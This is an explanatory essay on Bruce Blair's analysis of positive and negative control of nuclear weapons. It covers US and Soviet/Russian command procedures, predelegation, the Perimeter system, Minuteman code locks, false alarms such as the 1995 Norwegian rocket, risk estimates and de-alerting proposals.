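# Bruce Blair on Positive and Negative Control of Nuclear Weapons

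## The two demands on a nuclear command system and the origin of the terms

Bruce Blair (1947–2020) was an American scholar of nuclear command and control. He held that a country's command system (its leaders, warning sensors, command posts and communications) must carry out a legitimate launch order, even while enemy warheads are landing, and prevent any accidental, mistaken or unauthorized launch. Specialists call the first ability positive control and the second negative control. The two compete. For example, a missile crew that can fire without a code from Washington can still retaliate after Washington has been destroyed, but it can also launch without an order.

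From 1972 to 1974, Blair served at the bottom of the chain of command as an Air Force launch officer for Minuteman missiles, the intercontinental missiles that the United States keeps in underground silos. He told Jacobson (2018), in *Q&A*, that the job showed him how fast the launch process runs and how little room it leaves for questioning an order. In the early 1980s he ran a project at the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's research agency for technical questions, where he wrote a highly classified analysis of the command system. He was at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, from 1987 to 2000, and joined Princeton in 2013.

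### From sensor to launch crew

*The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a history written for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), lists what a command system does. It keeps count of the forces and their weapons, detects and assesses an attack, and warns the leadership. It sends the launch orders, stays in touch with the forces afterwards, and finds out what the strike achieved and what is left to strike with. The hard part is doing all of this during and after a nuclear attack on the country, because the headquarters and radio links are targets too. General Thomas Power led Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, from 1957 to 1964. He liked to say that without communications all he commanded was his desk, according to an official history by Strategic Air Command (1991).

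In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) described an American procedure that has to fit within a missile's flight time, about 30 minutes from the other side of the planet or 15 from a submarine closer in. Satellites and ground radars report the launch. Early-warning crews at two Air Force bases then have three minutes to give a first judgment on whether North America is under nuclear attack, according to *The End of Nuclear Warfighting* (Blair, Sleight and Foley 2018), an alternative to the government's own nuclear policy review. If it looks like an attack, an emergency conference call links the president with the senior advisers, or whichever of them the operators can reach. The head of Strategic Command, which now commands the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the options, sometimes in as little as 30 seconds. The president may then have six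 minutes or less to decide.

A military aide carries the war plans in a satchel called the "football". Once the president picks an option, officers in the Pentagon war room confirm the president's identity with a secret code, then send the launch order directly to the crews. The order is shorter than a tweet. It specifies the war plan and starting time, and includes a code that unlocks the weapons and another that the crews compare with one in their own safe. A Minuteman crew needs little more than a minute to run through its checklist, so up to 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's decision. Submarines could fire after about 15 minutes. Bombers already on full alert would need about eight hours to get within range. No one else has to agree to the launch, and the secretary of defense can only advise.

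### What each control requires

Blair and colleagues defined both terms in their review. Positive control means that the president can reliably order the use of nuclear weapons in response to an enemy nuclear attack. Negative control means that nobody can use the weapons "without direct presidential authorization", and that no series of accidents, disruption of the command network or other circumstance can lead to their use.

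John Steinbruner, a political scientist at Brookings, had made nearly the same distinction three decades earlier. In *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, Steinbruner (1986) defined negative control as the aim of preventing the unauthorized use of even a single nuclear weapon, and said this aim was dominant in peacetime. He defined positive control as the aim of ensuring that leaders can authorize a mission and that the forces will carry out their orders. He also explained why military organizations cannot settle for negative control alone. If they kept their peacetime safeguards unchanged in a severe crisis, an enemy could defeat them by destroying the central command.

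An attack that kills the leaders or cuts them off from their forces is called decapitation, and it is the standard example of how positive control could fail. About eight high-level American command centers can send the unlock codes. If an enemy destroyed all of them, surviving crews with intact missiles would be "nearly paralyzed" without the codes, as Blair and colleagues put it. Steinbruner estimated in 1986 that disabling either superpower's command system would take between 1 and 5 percent of the other's arsenal, and that 1 percent was probably enough.

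Negative control came close to failing in an incident that *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) dates to 1980. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, took a call in the middle of the night reporting that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. He was about to telephone President Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to decide, when he learned that other warning systems showed no attack. Someone had put a military exercise tape into a warning computer.

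That incident also exposes a gap in the definitions. If Carter had ordered a launch, the order would have been valid and the crews would have obeyed it, so negative control in Steinbruner's sense, which covers only unauthorized use, would not have failed. Blair's definition is wider, covering accidents and "other circumstances", but a launch that the president authorizes by mistake doesn't fit easily there either. It still makes more sense to count such a launch as a failure of negative control, because Blair regarded launch on a false warning as one of the main dangers of the arrangement, and a definition that left it out would miss much of what worried him.

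Most measures a government can take strengthen one control but somewhat weaken the other. A coded lock keeps a weapon or its launcher unusable until the crew enters a code held at a higher level. One kind, the permissive action link, is built into the weapon itself. The lock helps prevent unauthorized use, but it can also paralyze a crew that does not receive the code. The United States fitted such locks to its strategic bombers in 1970, to Minuteman launch centers in 1977 and to missile submarines only in 1997, and submarine crews still carry tools that could defeat theirs. Predelegation works in the opposite direction. The president authorizes military commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if the leadership is lost, which keeps retaliation possible after decapitation but allows more people to start a nuclear war.

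The timing of a launch raises the same problem. Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the warheads arrive. The command system still works when the order is given, but the evidence of an attack may be false. Riding out an attack means waiting until after the strike to decide whether and how to respond. This takes away the pressure to trust the sensors, but someone with the authority to respond has to survive the strike. De-alerting, a remedy Blair later championed, would change the weapons or the procedures so that a launch takes hours or days.

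### An older meaning of "positive control"

Blair was not the only analyst to use these terms. Steinbruner wrote in 1986 that outside observers had applied the label "negative control" and that it was not standard usage within the military. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, credits the categories to *Managing Nuclear Operations*, a 1987 Brookings volume that Steinbruner edited with two others. But Steinbruner was already treating the label as familiar a year earlier, so the volume is at most where many readers first saw it. The terms most likely originated among the small circle of civilian analysts, several of them connected with Brookings, who were studying nuclear command in the 1980s.

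"Positive control", by contrast, had been an official military term since the 1950s, with a meaning close to Blair's *negative* control. Strategic Air Command's bombers were vulnerable on their runways, and warning of a missile attack would be short and quite possibly wrong. In 1958 the Air Force chief of staff described a solution to the Joint Chiefs in *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. The bombers would take off on warning, and their crews would turn back at a set point along the route unless they received the "go" word. He called this "Fail Safe" and wrote that it gave "positive assurance" that the force would not continue to its targets without specific instructions. Burr reports that President Eisenhower approved the command's proposals for the system that year under the name "Positive Control".

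The word "positive" referred to the need for an affirmative order. Bombers that received no order went home, which in Blair's vocabulary is negative control. The scheme also provided positive control in Blair's sense, since bombers in the air could survive an attack on their bases and most of them would hear the order if it came. In tests the "go" word had reached 95 percent of the aircraft, so in a real war one bomber in twenty might have flown home with its bombs. The Air Force could accept that failure because positive control can be good enough on average. But it would have been a catastrophe if one bomber in twenty had gone on to its target without an order, so negative control has to hold for every weapon.

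This method worked only for aircraft. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so launching one on warning commits the country in a way that scrambling bombers does not. Even with bombers, control depended heavily on trusting the crews. Burr (2010) cites a former B-52 pilot, Don Clawson, who wrote that no electronic interlock stopped a crew from arming and dropping its bombs, contrary to what films of the time suggested.

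### Always and never

Political scientists often describe the same problem in terms that come from Peter Feaver, a scholar of civilian control over the military. His always/never dilemma is that nuclear weapons should always launch on a proper order and never without one. Giles David Arceneaux and Feaver restate it in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022). "Always" corresponds to positive control and "never" to negative control. Blair's terms mainly describe what the command system can do, while Feaver's describe what people demand of the arsenal, including the design of the bombs. A warhead that detonated in a plane crash would therefore violate "never" even if every commander had acted properly and every code had worked.

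Feaver also contrasts two ways of organizing command. Under assertive command, political leaders keep the decision to fire and physical control of the weapons, which makes unauthorized use less likely but slows a response. Under delegative command, lower-level officers hold the weapons and can decide for themselves, which makes the force harder to paralyze but easier to misuse. Every nuclear state has to hand over the ability to fire at some point, or no one could launch. Arceneaux and Feaver therefore sort states by when they hand it over: in peacetime, early in a crisis or late in one. The crews of American missile submarines in the Cold War could fire even if they lost contact with Washington. Narang, who had argued for a similar approach in 2019, thinks Pakistan keeps tight control in peacetime but would probably release it early in a crisis with India, while China would wait until it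 gave the order to launch.

Narang links assertive command to negative control and delegative command to positive control, because under delegation the force can still fire when the leadership is dead. Blair's definition doesn't quite fit that scheme, since his positive control is the *president's* ability to order a response. A general who fires on predelegated authority because the president is dead may satisfy "always", but the presidential control Blair wanted to preserve has already been lost. Blair and colleagues therefore recommended a command network strong enough that presidents would have little reason to hand their authority to military officers.

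### Blair's own use of the pair

The 2018 review uses the two terms, but in several shorter pieces Blair described the same tension without them. Writing for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States in 1998, he warned that Russian forces were growing more susceptible to "accidental, unauthorized or mistaken launch", all ways that negative control can fail. In *Primed and ready* (2007), he argued that Washington and Moscow both claimed to put tight control of their arsenals first but let Cold War priorities undermine it. In *Mad Fiction* (2014), a review of Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, he described the official story of the Cold War, in which both controls held and survivable forces stayed firmly under the control of the two leaders.

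In his article on launch authority, from the same year as the review, Blair described a problem that positive and negative control do not cover. He praised the launch procedure for keeping the decision with an elected president and for allowing a fast response, but pointed out that the same features would let a deranged president start a nuclear war that nobody could stop. Such a war would violate neither positive nor negative control as he defined them, because the order would be authentic and the crews would carry it out. He told Jacobson that Cold War planners had assumed a sane leader, and that for a long time most specialists, including himself, had given the matter little thought.

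Blair studied the weakness of the command system for most of his career. American strategists had spent a quarter of a century asking how many weapons would survive a Soviet first strike. In *Strategic Command and Control*, Blair (1985) examined the system that would have to direct those weapons. Arceneaux and Feaver cite the book for the danger that a vulnerable command system can force leaders in a crisis to choose between using their weapons and losing them.

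## 1985 to 1993: why preparing for decapitation weakened safeguards

In his 1985 book, Blair objected to judging deterrence by the number of weapons that would survive a first strike. Surviving weapons are useless if nobody is left to order their launch, or if the order can't reach the crews. Steinbruner thought a small strike would disable a command system. He expected many weapons to survive such a strike, but not the organizations that managed them.

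Blair concluded that this weakness ruled out an effective retaliatory strike and also invited a Soviet first strike. An enemy has no reason to attack if it must destroy nearly all of several thousand protected warheads, but it may be tempted if a few dozen hits on command posts and radio stations would leave those warheads without orders.

The United States did have backups. Strategic Air Command kept a command post called Looking Glass in the air around the clock, in case a strike destroyed its headquarters. Blair served in that unit in the early 1970s and recalled that nobody had much confidence that the plane would survive or that its radios would reach far enough. A nuclear explosion high above the country would have released an electromagnetic pulse, a surge that burns out electronics, which might have made the plane crash. Another backup was a set of six Minuteman missiles carrying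 radio transmitters that would broadcast the launch order in flight. But their crews depended heavily on getting the order from Looking Glass, so the two seemingly separate channels could easily have failed together.

Besides Blair's memories, the evidence includes several declassified studies of decapitation that Eric Schlosser obtained for his book on nuclear accidents. According to Blair, all of them found that a small number of Soviet weapons could destroy both the American leadership and its means of sending launch orders.

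These findings undercut a well-known theory of why nuclear weapons keep the peace. According to *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of recent books on nuclear competition, that theory rests on the idea that neither side can win a war if both have a secure second-strike arsenal. Blair doubted that the arsenals were secure in the way the theory requires. His claim that retaliation was ruled out still seems too strong, since American submarine crews could fire without hearing from Washington, and no Soviet planner could have been sure that they wouldn't. But the rest of his argument requires only that leaders on both sides doubted they could wait for the warheads to land and then respond.

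### Four ways to make retaliation more certain

In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, Blair (1993) examined the dangers that had built up inside both command systems, drawing on talks with American and Russian experts, including Russian officers who had served on missile and submarine launch crews. Governments that could not count on riding out an attack had four ways to make retaliation more likely, all of which weakened negative control.

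The United States prepared for the loss of the president by predelegating launch authority. Every Cold War president except Kennedy explicitly did so, according to Blair and colleagues. Kennedy's advisers thought the arrangements he inherited from Eisenhower were likely to lead to an unauthorized launch and urged him to end them. But he worried that overruling a revered general would hurt his standing at the Pentagon, and he neither signed new predelegation letters nor revoked Eisenhower's.

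General Power, who led Strategic Air Command during the Cuban missile crisis, therefore believed that he could send the launch order himself if he lost contact with Kennedy. It is unclear whether such an order would have been authorized, and that uncertainty is a weakness in negative control. Blair wrote that the country came closer to a strike directed by Power than anyone realized at the time. He offered little evidence beyond the communications problems of those weeks, so the claim is better read as his judgment than as established fact.

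Soviet leaders refused to predelegate launch authority, a step that would have gone against their political culture of strict central control. Their engineers built Perimeter, or the "dead hand". On November 13, 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. In his *New York Times* article *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) revealed that the Soviets had been exercising a system that could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead.

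Blair's later description, in *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, is more qualified. It calls the system "quasi-automatic" because the General Staff, the top military command, must first switch it on. The General Staff can do so if the political leaders have no clear picture of an apparent attack or fail to authorize retaliation in time. The system's radio nodes must then detect nuclear explosions on Russian territory and lose contact with the General Staff. If both happen, command rockets and underground antennas send launch signals, and missiles launch from silos and mobile launchers without any action by their crews.

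Because both conditions must hold, a single faulty sensor or cut cable should not start a war. The arrangement is weaker in a limited war, when a few enemy warheads could both cause the explosions and break the communications. The system would then launch everything while the General Staff was alive but cut off, and perhaps trying to stop the fighting.

Two of the people who built Perimeter, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, saw it as a safeguard. Warfare Sims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* article in which they said it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders in a crisis. A leader who knows that retaliation is guaranteed has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. This would also help explain why the Soviets kept the system secret, since it could restrain their own leaders without Washington knowing about it but could not deter Washington that way. If they were right, Perimeter reduced the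 risk of a hasty decision at the top but added a risk of mechanical error further down, and nobody outside the Soviet command could say which effect was larger.

Launch on warning keeps the decision with the president but leaves only minutes to make it. Although it was in principle one option among several, Blair argued that planners at Strategic Air Command had made it nearly compulsory. They had assigned some of the most important Soviet targets to land-based missiles that would survive only if they were launched before the enemy warheads arrived. A president who waited would have wrecked the war plan, which by 1986 covered about 16,000 targets. General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, said that what the planners had constructed "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch".

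Some insiders thought launching on warning was a poor option even on military grounds. William Odom, an Army general who worked for Brzezinski in the Carter White House, advised dropping it from the war plan, but the government kept it. According to the National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019), one of his reasons was that the explosions from a hurried first salvo could destroy American missiles arriving in a later one.

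Preparing for decapitation might not even have worked against the attack that worried Blair most. Missiles from Soviet submarines off the American coast could have reached Washington in about six minutes, possibly before anyone had told the president. The Soviets had the same fear about the Pershing II, an American missile due to arrive in Western Europe in the early 1980s. They developed and tested a link that would let the political leaders fire some land-based missiles without going through the General Staff. This would have saved a few minutes, but it would also have removed people who might have noticed a mistake.

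The fourth way to deal with the threat of decapitation was preemption, or striking first because an enemy attack seems imminent. The command system would still be intact, so the order would almost certainly get through. Blair believed that doubts about the other three methods had made preemption the preferred option on both sides. A preemptive strike ordered by the president would be fully authorized, and in that narrow sense it would not breach negative control. But it would require only a belief about what the enemy was going to do, whereas launch on warning requires sensors to report missiles in flight. Blair's evidence for the preference comes mostly from planning and the alert posture, which show what the forces were ready to do but not what a president would have chosen.

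### An illustration with numbers

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose a country can follow one of three rules: never launch on warning, launch only when the evidence of an attack is very strong (a high threshold), or launch on weaker evidence (a low threshold). With the high threshold, the launch order goes out in time in 40 percent of real attacks, and one in 10,000 false alarms leads to a mistaken launch. With the low threshold, those figures rise to 80 percent and one in 1,000.

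If the order does not go out in time, the country can still retaliate as long as its command system survives. Suppose a fragile system has a 10 percent chance of surviving and a sturdy one has a 90 percent chance. The chance of answering a real attack is 1 − (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*), where *w* is the chance of launching in time and *s* is the chance that the command system survives. For a fragile system with a high threshold, this is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9, or 46 percent. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 50 separate false alarms.

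| Rule | Answers a real attack, fragile command | Answers a real attack, sturdy command | Mistaken launch in 50 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never launch on warning | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| High threshold | 46% | 94% | 0.5% |
| Low threshold | 82% | 98% | 4.9% |

With a fragile system, moving from the high threshold to the low one raises the chance of retaliating after an attack by 36 percentage points. A government could easily decide that this gain justifies a tenfold rise in the risk of a mistaken launch. With a sturdy system, the same move adds only 4 points for the same extra risk, and a government that gave up launch on warning altogether would still retaliate after nine attacks in ten.

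The country can make its command system sturdier by better protecting its leaders and radio links, which raises *s* without adding new ways to launch by mistake. Predelegation and Perimeter also raise *s*, but each adds its own risk of a mistaken or unauthorized launch, which the last column would have to include.

Real estimates need more than the table. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) used fault trees, which trace the combinations of events that could lead to a launch, and a statistical model of how often false alarms arrive. The table also treats every false alarm as equally dangerous, although an alarm on a quiet day is much less likely to be believed than one during a confrontation.

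### How a crisis shifts the balance

Steinbruner expected the whole military organization to move towards positive control as war approached, because peacetime safeguards would encourage a decapitation attack in a severe crisis. Commanders have plans for raising the alert level, dispersing forces and preparing to fire.

The leadership orders some of these changes but cannot direct them all, because the procedures are too complex and spread out, and they depend on what individual weapons commanders see around them. Steinbruner therefore expected part of the shift to happen spontaneously, with effects nobody could know in advance. Each side would also watch the other's preparations through its sensors, and might well mistake a precaution for a step towards attack.

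Blair had two crises to draw on. In 1962, while Kennedy's advisers were trying to keep tight control of the Cuban missile crisis, an American reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the Navy hunted Soviet submarines under its own rules of engagement without the advisers knowing beforehand. In 1973, during the war in the Middle East, American officials ordered a nuclear alert as a secret signal to Moscow, not realizing that they could not hide such an alert from the public.

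Steinbruner treated these cases as limited evidence because the Cuban crisis came before either side had fully built its command system and the 1973 alert was one-sided. He also conceded that none of the episodes had done serious harm and that some may have helped to settle the crises. The cases are good evidence that leaders lose track of what their forces are doing, but weaker evidence that this leads to war.

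The problem would get worse once a war started, and the safeguards would be at their weakest while a president was trying to keep it small. In *Right of Launch*, published after Blair's death, Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020) looked at what happens after a president orders a small nuclear strike. The president might reasonably also send the crews unlock codes for further strikes, in case a missile fails or communications break down. The crews would then hold codes they did not have in peacetime, and later strikes would need no new proof that the president had ordered them. If the president decided to stop, new codes would have to be physically delivered to every base and submarine, which often takes a full day at a missile base and can take weeks for a submarine at sea.

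### Coded locks

Code locks should resist this drift, since a crew without the code cannot fire, however alarmed it is. That also gave the commanders responsible for retaliation reason to dislike them. The Minuteman launch centers did not get these locks until 1977, about 15 years after the first missiles went on alert.

Blair and the Air Force disagreed about what had been in place before that date. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) described asking Robert McNamara, secretary of defense for most of the 1960s, what he had believed about locks on the missiles at the time. McNamara was furious to learn that Strategic Air Command had installed the locks but set them all to zeros, a combination every crew knew. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*, an essay that quotes the article at length, includes Blair's explanation that the command worried much less about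 an unauthorized launch than about a safeguard interfering with a wartime order.

The Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman missile. Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own technical manuals. The 1973 manual lists eight zeros as the panel's normal setting, and the launch checklist from that period has no step for entering a code. An unlock code first appears in the checklist in the 1978 edition.

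Blair's best evidence is Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977. It records that the command needed to remove the enabling code from the launch centers, so that a crew could no longer launch on its own, and to install a new panel that worked only with a code sent in the launch order. Blair's claim that the switches stayed at zero during a launch, not just in normal conditions, rests partly on his own testimony and that of other crew members. Whether or not he is right about that, the crews had everything they needed to fire until 1977, and the lock did almost nothing to stop an unauthorized launch.

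The change followed from a plan to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted to employ fewer crews, who would be on duty more often, so it decided to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. That meant relaxing the rule that two people must watch each other at all times near nuclear weapons. On this account, the new lock, which was the most important technical safeguard on the Minuteman force, was introduced to compensate for relaxing that rule.

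The missiles also show how one design can serve both positive and negative control. A squadron has fifty missiles and five launch centers. A single crew can launch the whole squadron after a delay unless another surviving crew blocks it, so the squadron can still retaliate if an attack destroys four of the centers. Before 1977, the main safeguards against an unauthorized launch were the two-officer rule and the other crews' veto. Now the crew also needs a code from outside.

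### The argument over evidence

In 1994 the journal *Security Studies* published an exchange about the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. Bradley Thayer, a political scientist, wrote a long review essay, and Feaver, Blair and Scott Sagan also contributed. Sagan had just published *The Limits of Safety*, a study of accidents and near-accidents in the American nuclear forces. The contributors disagreed about the quality of the evidence, how far organizations were to blame, and what to conclude from there never having been an accidental nuclear war.

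In 1994 it was reasonable to question Blair's evidence, because he relied on his own service, classified work he could not cite and conversations with Russian officers, none of which an outsider could check. Some of it has held up well since. The first documents confirming predelegation became public in 1998, and the official history supports his account of the Minuteman locks. His claims about what leaders and generals would have done in a crisis remain much harder to test.

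Near-accidents can also be interpreted in more than one way. In 2015, Blair quoted a warning to crews in the 1962 Minuteman manual that after one kind of malfunction, about half of the conditions for a launch had been met and one more error could start a countdown. Blair took this as proof that the Air Force's claims of perfect safety were false. A defender of the system could reply that the other half had not been met and that the crews had instructions for dealing with the fault.

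Blair and Sagan emphasized different causes. Sagan wrote that the problems he had found reflected "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetent organizations (quoted in Milan 2016, *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). Blair put more of the blame on particular choices, above all those of war planners who worked in secret and resisted civilian oversight. If Blair is right, a government can remove much of the danger by changing its war plans and alert levels. On Sagan's view, some of it would remain even then. Blair does not seem to have seen the two accounts as rivals, since he called Sagan's book, in the same journal, the most painstaking study of nuclear weapons safety ever written.

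The critics' most natural argument is that no accidental war has happened, which is some evidence that the risk was low. If the risk had been 10 percent a year, the chance of avoiding such a war for thirty years would have been only about 4 percent. But at 2 percent a year, a risk no government would knowingly accept, the chance is still better than even. The record therefore rules out the most alarming estimates but is consistent with Blair's concern. Sagan concluded that the military had done worse than people knew at the time but better than anyone should have expected.

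Blair and Steinbruner replied that most of this accident-free record comes from peacetime. *The Effects of Warning on Strategic Stability* argued that governments had applied the safety standards used for rare disasters, such as reactor meltdowns, only to the peacetime operation of nuclear forces, and not to an advanced crisis or combat. The superpowers never went through a severe crisis with both of their mature command systems on full alert, so decades without an accident are weak evidence of how the safeguards would have held up in one.

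## 1993 to 2020: false alarms, de-alerting and a force that can wait

By 1993 the Soviet Union no longer existed, but the United States and Russia still kept thousands of warheads ready to launch on warning. In 1998 Blair warned the ballistic missile commission about Russian forces, largely because Russia depended more than ever on launching quickly while the sensors that were supposed to justify a launch were breaking down.

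Only three of Russia's nine modern early-warning radars worked. Seven of its ten older radars stood in other former Soviet republics, which might shut them down. Its satellites watched the American missile fields but not the oceans. The weapons best able to survive an attack had mostly stopped moving. The navy kept about two of its 26 missile submarines at sea, and only one or two regiments of truck-mounted missiles were hidden in the field. About forty more regiments kept their trucks in garages, which were easier to destroy than silos.

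Blair thought the General Staff feared that a systematic attack would leave it only tens of weapons for a response. It therefore planned to launch on warning even from submarines tied up in port, whose crews had shown they could fire 9 to 15 minutes after receiving an order.

Western submarines patrolled about 2,000 miles from Moscow, so Russia had less than 15 minutes between detecting enemy missiles and launching its own. Its president had to decide within 10. Blair and colleagues later gave a shorter figure, two to four minutes from when ground radars detected the missiles. Commanders near Moscow could then fire the silo missiles by remote control in 20 seconds.

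### The Norwegian rocket

On January 25, 1995, Russian radars began tracking an American scientific rocket launched from near the Norwegian coast to study the Northern Lights. The operators thought it might be a missile from a Western submarine, the kind of attack that would leave them the least time to respond. Russia had no satellites monitoring the ocean, so they could not check the radar data against a second type of sensor.

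In Blair's 1998 account, the command system then began a countdown to a launch decision for the first time in its history. The alarm activated President Yeltsin's nuclear suitcase and triggered an emergency teleconference with his advisers. After about eight minutes, they established that the rocket was no threat, roughly two minutes before the deadline for a decision.

Sixteen years later, Blair published a different version in an appendix to his review of Schlosser's book. He reported that a top general on duty in Russia's missile forces had told him the alarm ended before anyone contacted Yeltsin. In this version, Yeltsin re-enacted the event soon afterwards, with himself in charge of the suitcase, to look tough during the war in Chechnya. Blair did not say which version was true, but he noted that Yeltsin was the main source for the usual one. The general may also have preferred a story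 in which his own service caught the mistake.

If the general was right, officers lower in the chain of command stopped a false alarm in time, and the incident is much weaker evidence that a president nearly launched by mistake. But in both versions, a research rocket set off a serious alarm in peacetime, when relations between the two countries were fairly good.

### Pressure on an American president

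Blair wrote in his article on launch authority that insiders call it "jamming" when the American procedure rushes a president into ordering retaliation. A president can refuse to launch, but everyone else on the call is following a checklist and expects an order to retaliate.

Advisers who might urge caution may not be on the call. In exercises and real missile alerts during the 2010s, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. The president also has only about 10 minutes to get safely out of the White House and has to make the decision during the same few minutes. It is hard to take part in a secure conference while boarding a helicopter.

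Strategic Command had begun calling these conferences earlier to gain time, sometimes before a foreign missile had left its launch pad. Calling them earlier gives the president more time but worse information. According to Blair, no Cold War false alarm reached the president, but by 2018 presidents had received several warnings of ambiguous threats.

No president has ever had to decide during what looked like a full-scale attack, so Blair's claim about the pressure is hard to test. His best evidence is what Brzezinski told him in 2009 about the false alarm that nearly led him to wake Carter. Brzezinski's biggest worry had been how to convince a groggy president that the attack was real and needed an immediate response. (Blair blamed a faulty computer chip for that alarm, not an exercise tape. So did McDonnell (2018), in *Prove It*, who linked the tape to a separate alarm.)

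### An estimate of the risk

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch in response to a false alarm. They traced an alarm through three levels of American warning conference. The first follows a report from one type of sensor, the second usually requires confirmation from another type, and the third brings in the president. Between 1977 and 1983 there were 43 to 255 first-level conferences a year, and either zero or two second-level conferences a year. No American alarm is known to have reached the third level.

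They then estimated how likely an alarm was to move up a level, how likely a leader was to launch, and how often a crisis would occur. Most of these inputs were very uncertain, so they gave each one a range and ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. In the June 2013 preprint, the average result was a 2 percent chance per year and the median was 0.9 percent. The middle 90 percent of results were between 0.02 and 7 percent. When they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the average fell to 1 percent.

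The model's counts of false alarms came from other analysts, but its picture of a crisis draws heavily on Blair. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”*, cite his finding that the North American warning command gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions. Any two of these were enough for a high-confidence report of an attack. In a crisis the intelligence would already look alarming, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce such a report. Even an unexplained sensor failure could count as a sign of attack.

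The weakest input is the chance that a leader would launch. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues had only one case, the Norwegian rocket, in which Yeltsin did not launch. They represented the unknown probability *p* by the density 2(1 − *p*), which has an average of one third. If Blair's general was right, there were no cases, and the same method would give an average of one half. Evidence that the alarm had stopped safely at a lower level would therefore raise this part of the estimate, which is a good reason not to rely on the headline figure.

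Barrett and colleagues gave more weight to the ranges and trends than to particular values. Their model is more useful for comparing remedies. In their model, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year if both countries kept their submarines far from each other's coasts, and would fall by roughly half if both took their forces off alert half the time.

### Taking missiles off alert

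Blair wanted to go much further, and he had a precedent. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the strategic bombers off alert, along with 450 older Minuteman missiles and the missiles on ten submarines. This took only days. A week later the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev ordered the deactivation of more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines.

Blair dismissed the 1994 agreement in which Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin promised to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. Crews could restore the wartime targets in seconds, so the agreement did not slow a launch. To do that, de-alerting had to make changes that people could not quickly undo.

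In 2018, Blair and colleagues proposed measures that would take 24 to 72 hours to reverse. Maintenance crews could switch off the launch circuits inside each missile silo, and someone would have to re-enter every silo to turn them back on. Crews could also remove the warheads and store them elsewhere. Submarine crews could remove the parts that supply electricity for ejecting the missiles, and would no longer have to stay in constant contact with headquarters. British missile submarines already operated at similar notice.

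False alarms usually last minutes, so a force that needs a day to get ready can't respond to one by mistake. The delay would also give commanders time to discover an unauthorized order. But de-alerting alone strengthens only negative control. If an attack is real, a silo-based missile that can't launch for a day will probably be destroyed, and positive control will have failed.

### A force that could wait

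The 2018 plan dealt with this problem by changing the forces and their targets. Blair and colleagues wanted to retire all the silo missiles and rely on five new submarines carrying 640 warheads. Three of the submarines, with 384 warheads, would normally be at sea. Forty bombers would stay in reserve, off alert, with 450 warheads in central storage.

This smaller force would threaten Russia's or China's leadership facilities and economy, including power plants, refineries and banking networks, and would no longer aim at their nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons have to be hit before they are launched, but the new targets would still be there a day or a week later. Many of these targets are in or near cities, so Blair and his colleagues wanted the president to have conventional options for striking them.

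The most urgent spending would go to the command system. If sensors reported an attack, the first priority would be getting the president or a successor to a command post that could survive, and a decision about retaliation could come later. Retiring the silo missiles would also remove the need for their underground and airborne launch centers, so the military could concentrate on its links to the submarines. Blair and colleagues suggested launching replacement satellites from submarines after an attack, and giving one official the budget and authority to manage the whole network.

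Blair thought a country could strengthen both controls at once by making sure its leaders, their communications and its submarines could all survive an attack. Retaliation would then not depend on a quick decision, so the president could wait out a doubtful warning and would have less reason to predelegate authority. Coded locks would also be less of a handicap, because someone would still be alive to send the codes. The table in the previous section shows the same effect, with a country that had a sturdy command system losing little by giving up launch on warning.

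### Would it work in a crisis?

The Pentagon worried mainly that a crisis would set off a race to put weapons back on alert. Each side would see the other's preparations and hurry to catch up, and the faster one might be tempted to strike first. Blair and his colleagues replied that a lead in this race would be worthless as long as both sides had forces that could survive an attack and retaliate a day or more later.

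That reply depends on Russia's forces as well as America's. In 1998, by Blair's own account, Russia had very few weapons that could survive an attack. By 2018 he estimated that it had about ten regiments of mobile missiles hidden in the field, and that enough would survive a surprise attack to hit 100 American cities. The reply is much stronger for 2018 than for 1998. It still doesn't rule out a race, because frightened leaders might start one even if they had nothing to gain by winning.

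Inspections might calm them, but Barrett and colleagues cite the difficulty of verifying alert levels as a major reason governments have not adopted many of these measures. They modeled an alternative from Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, in which each side takes its weapons off alert part of the time and keeps the schedule secret, so that an attacker would never know when to strike.

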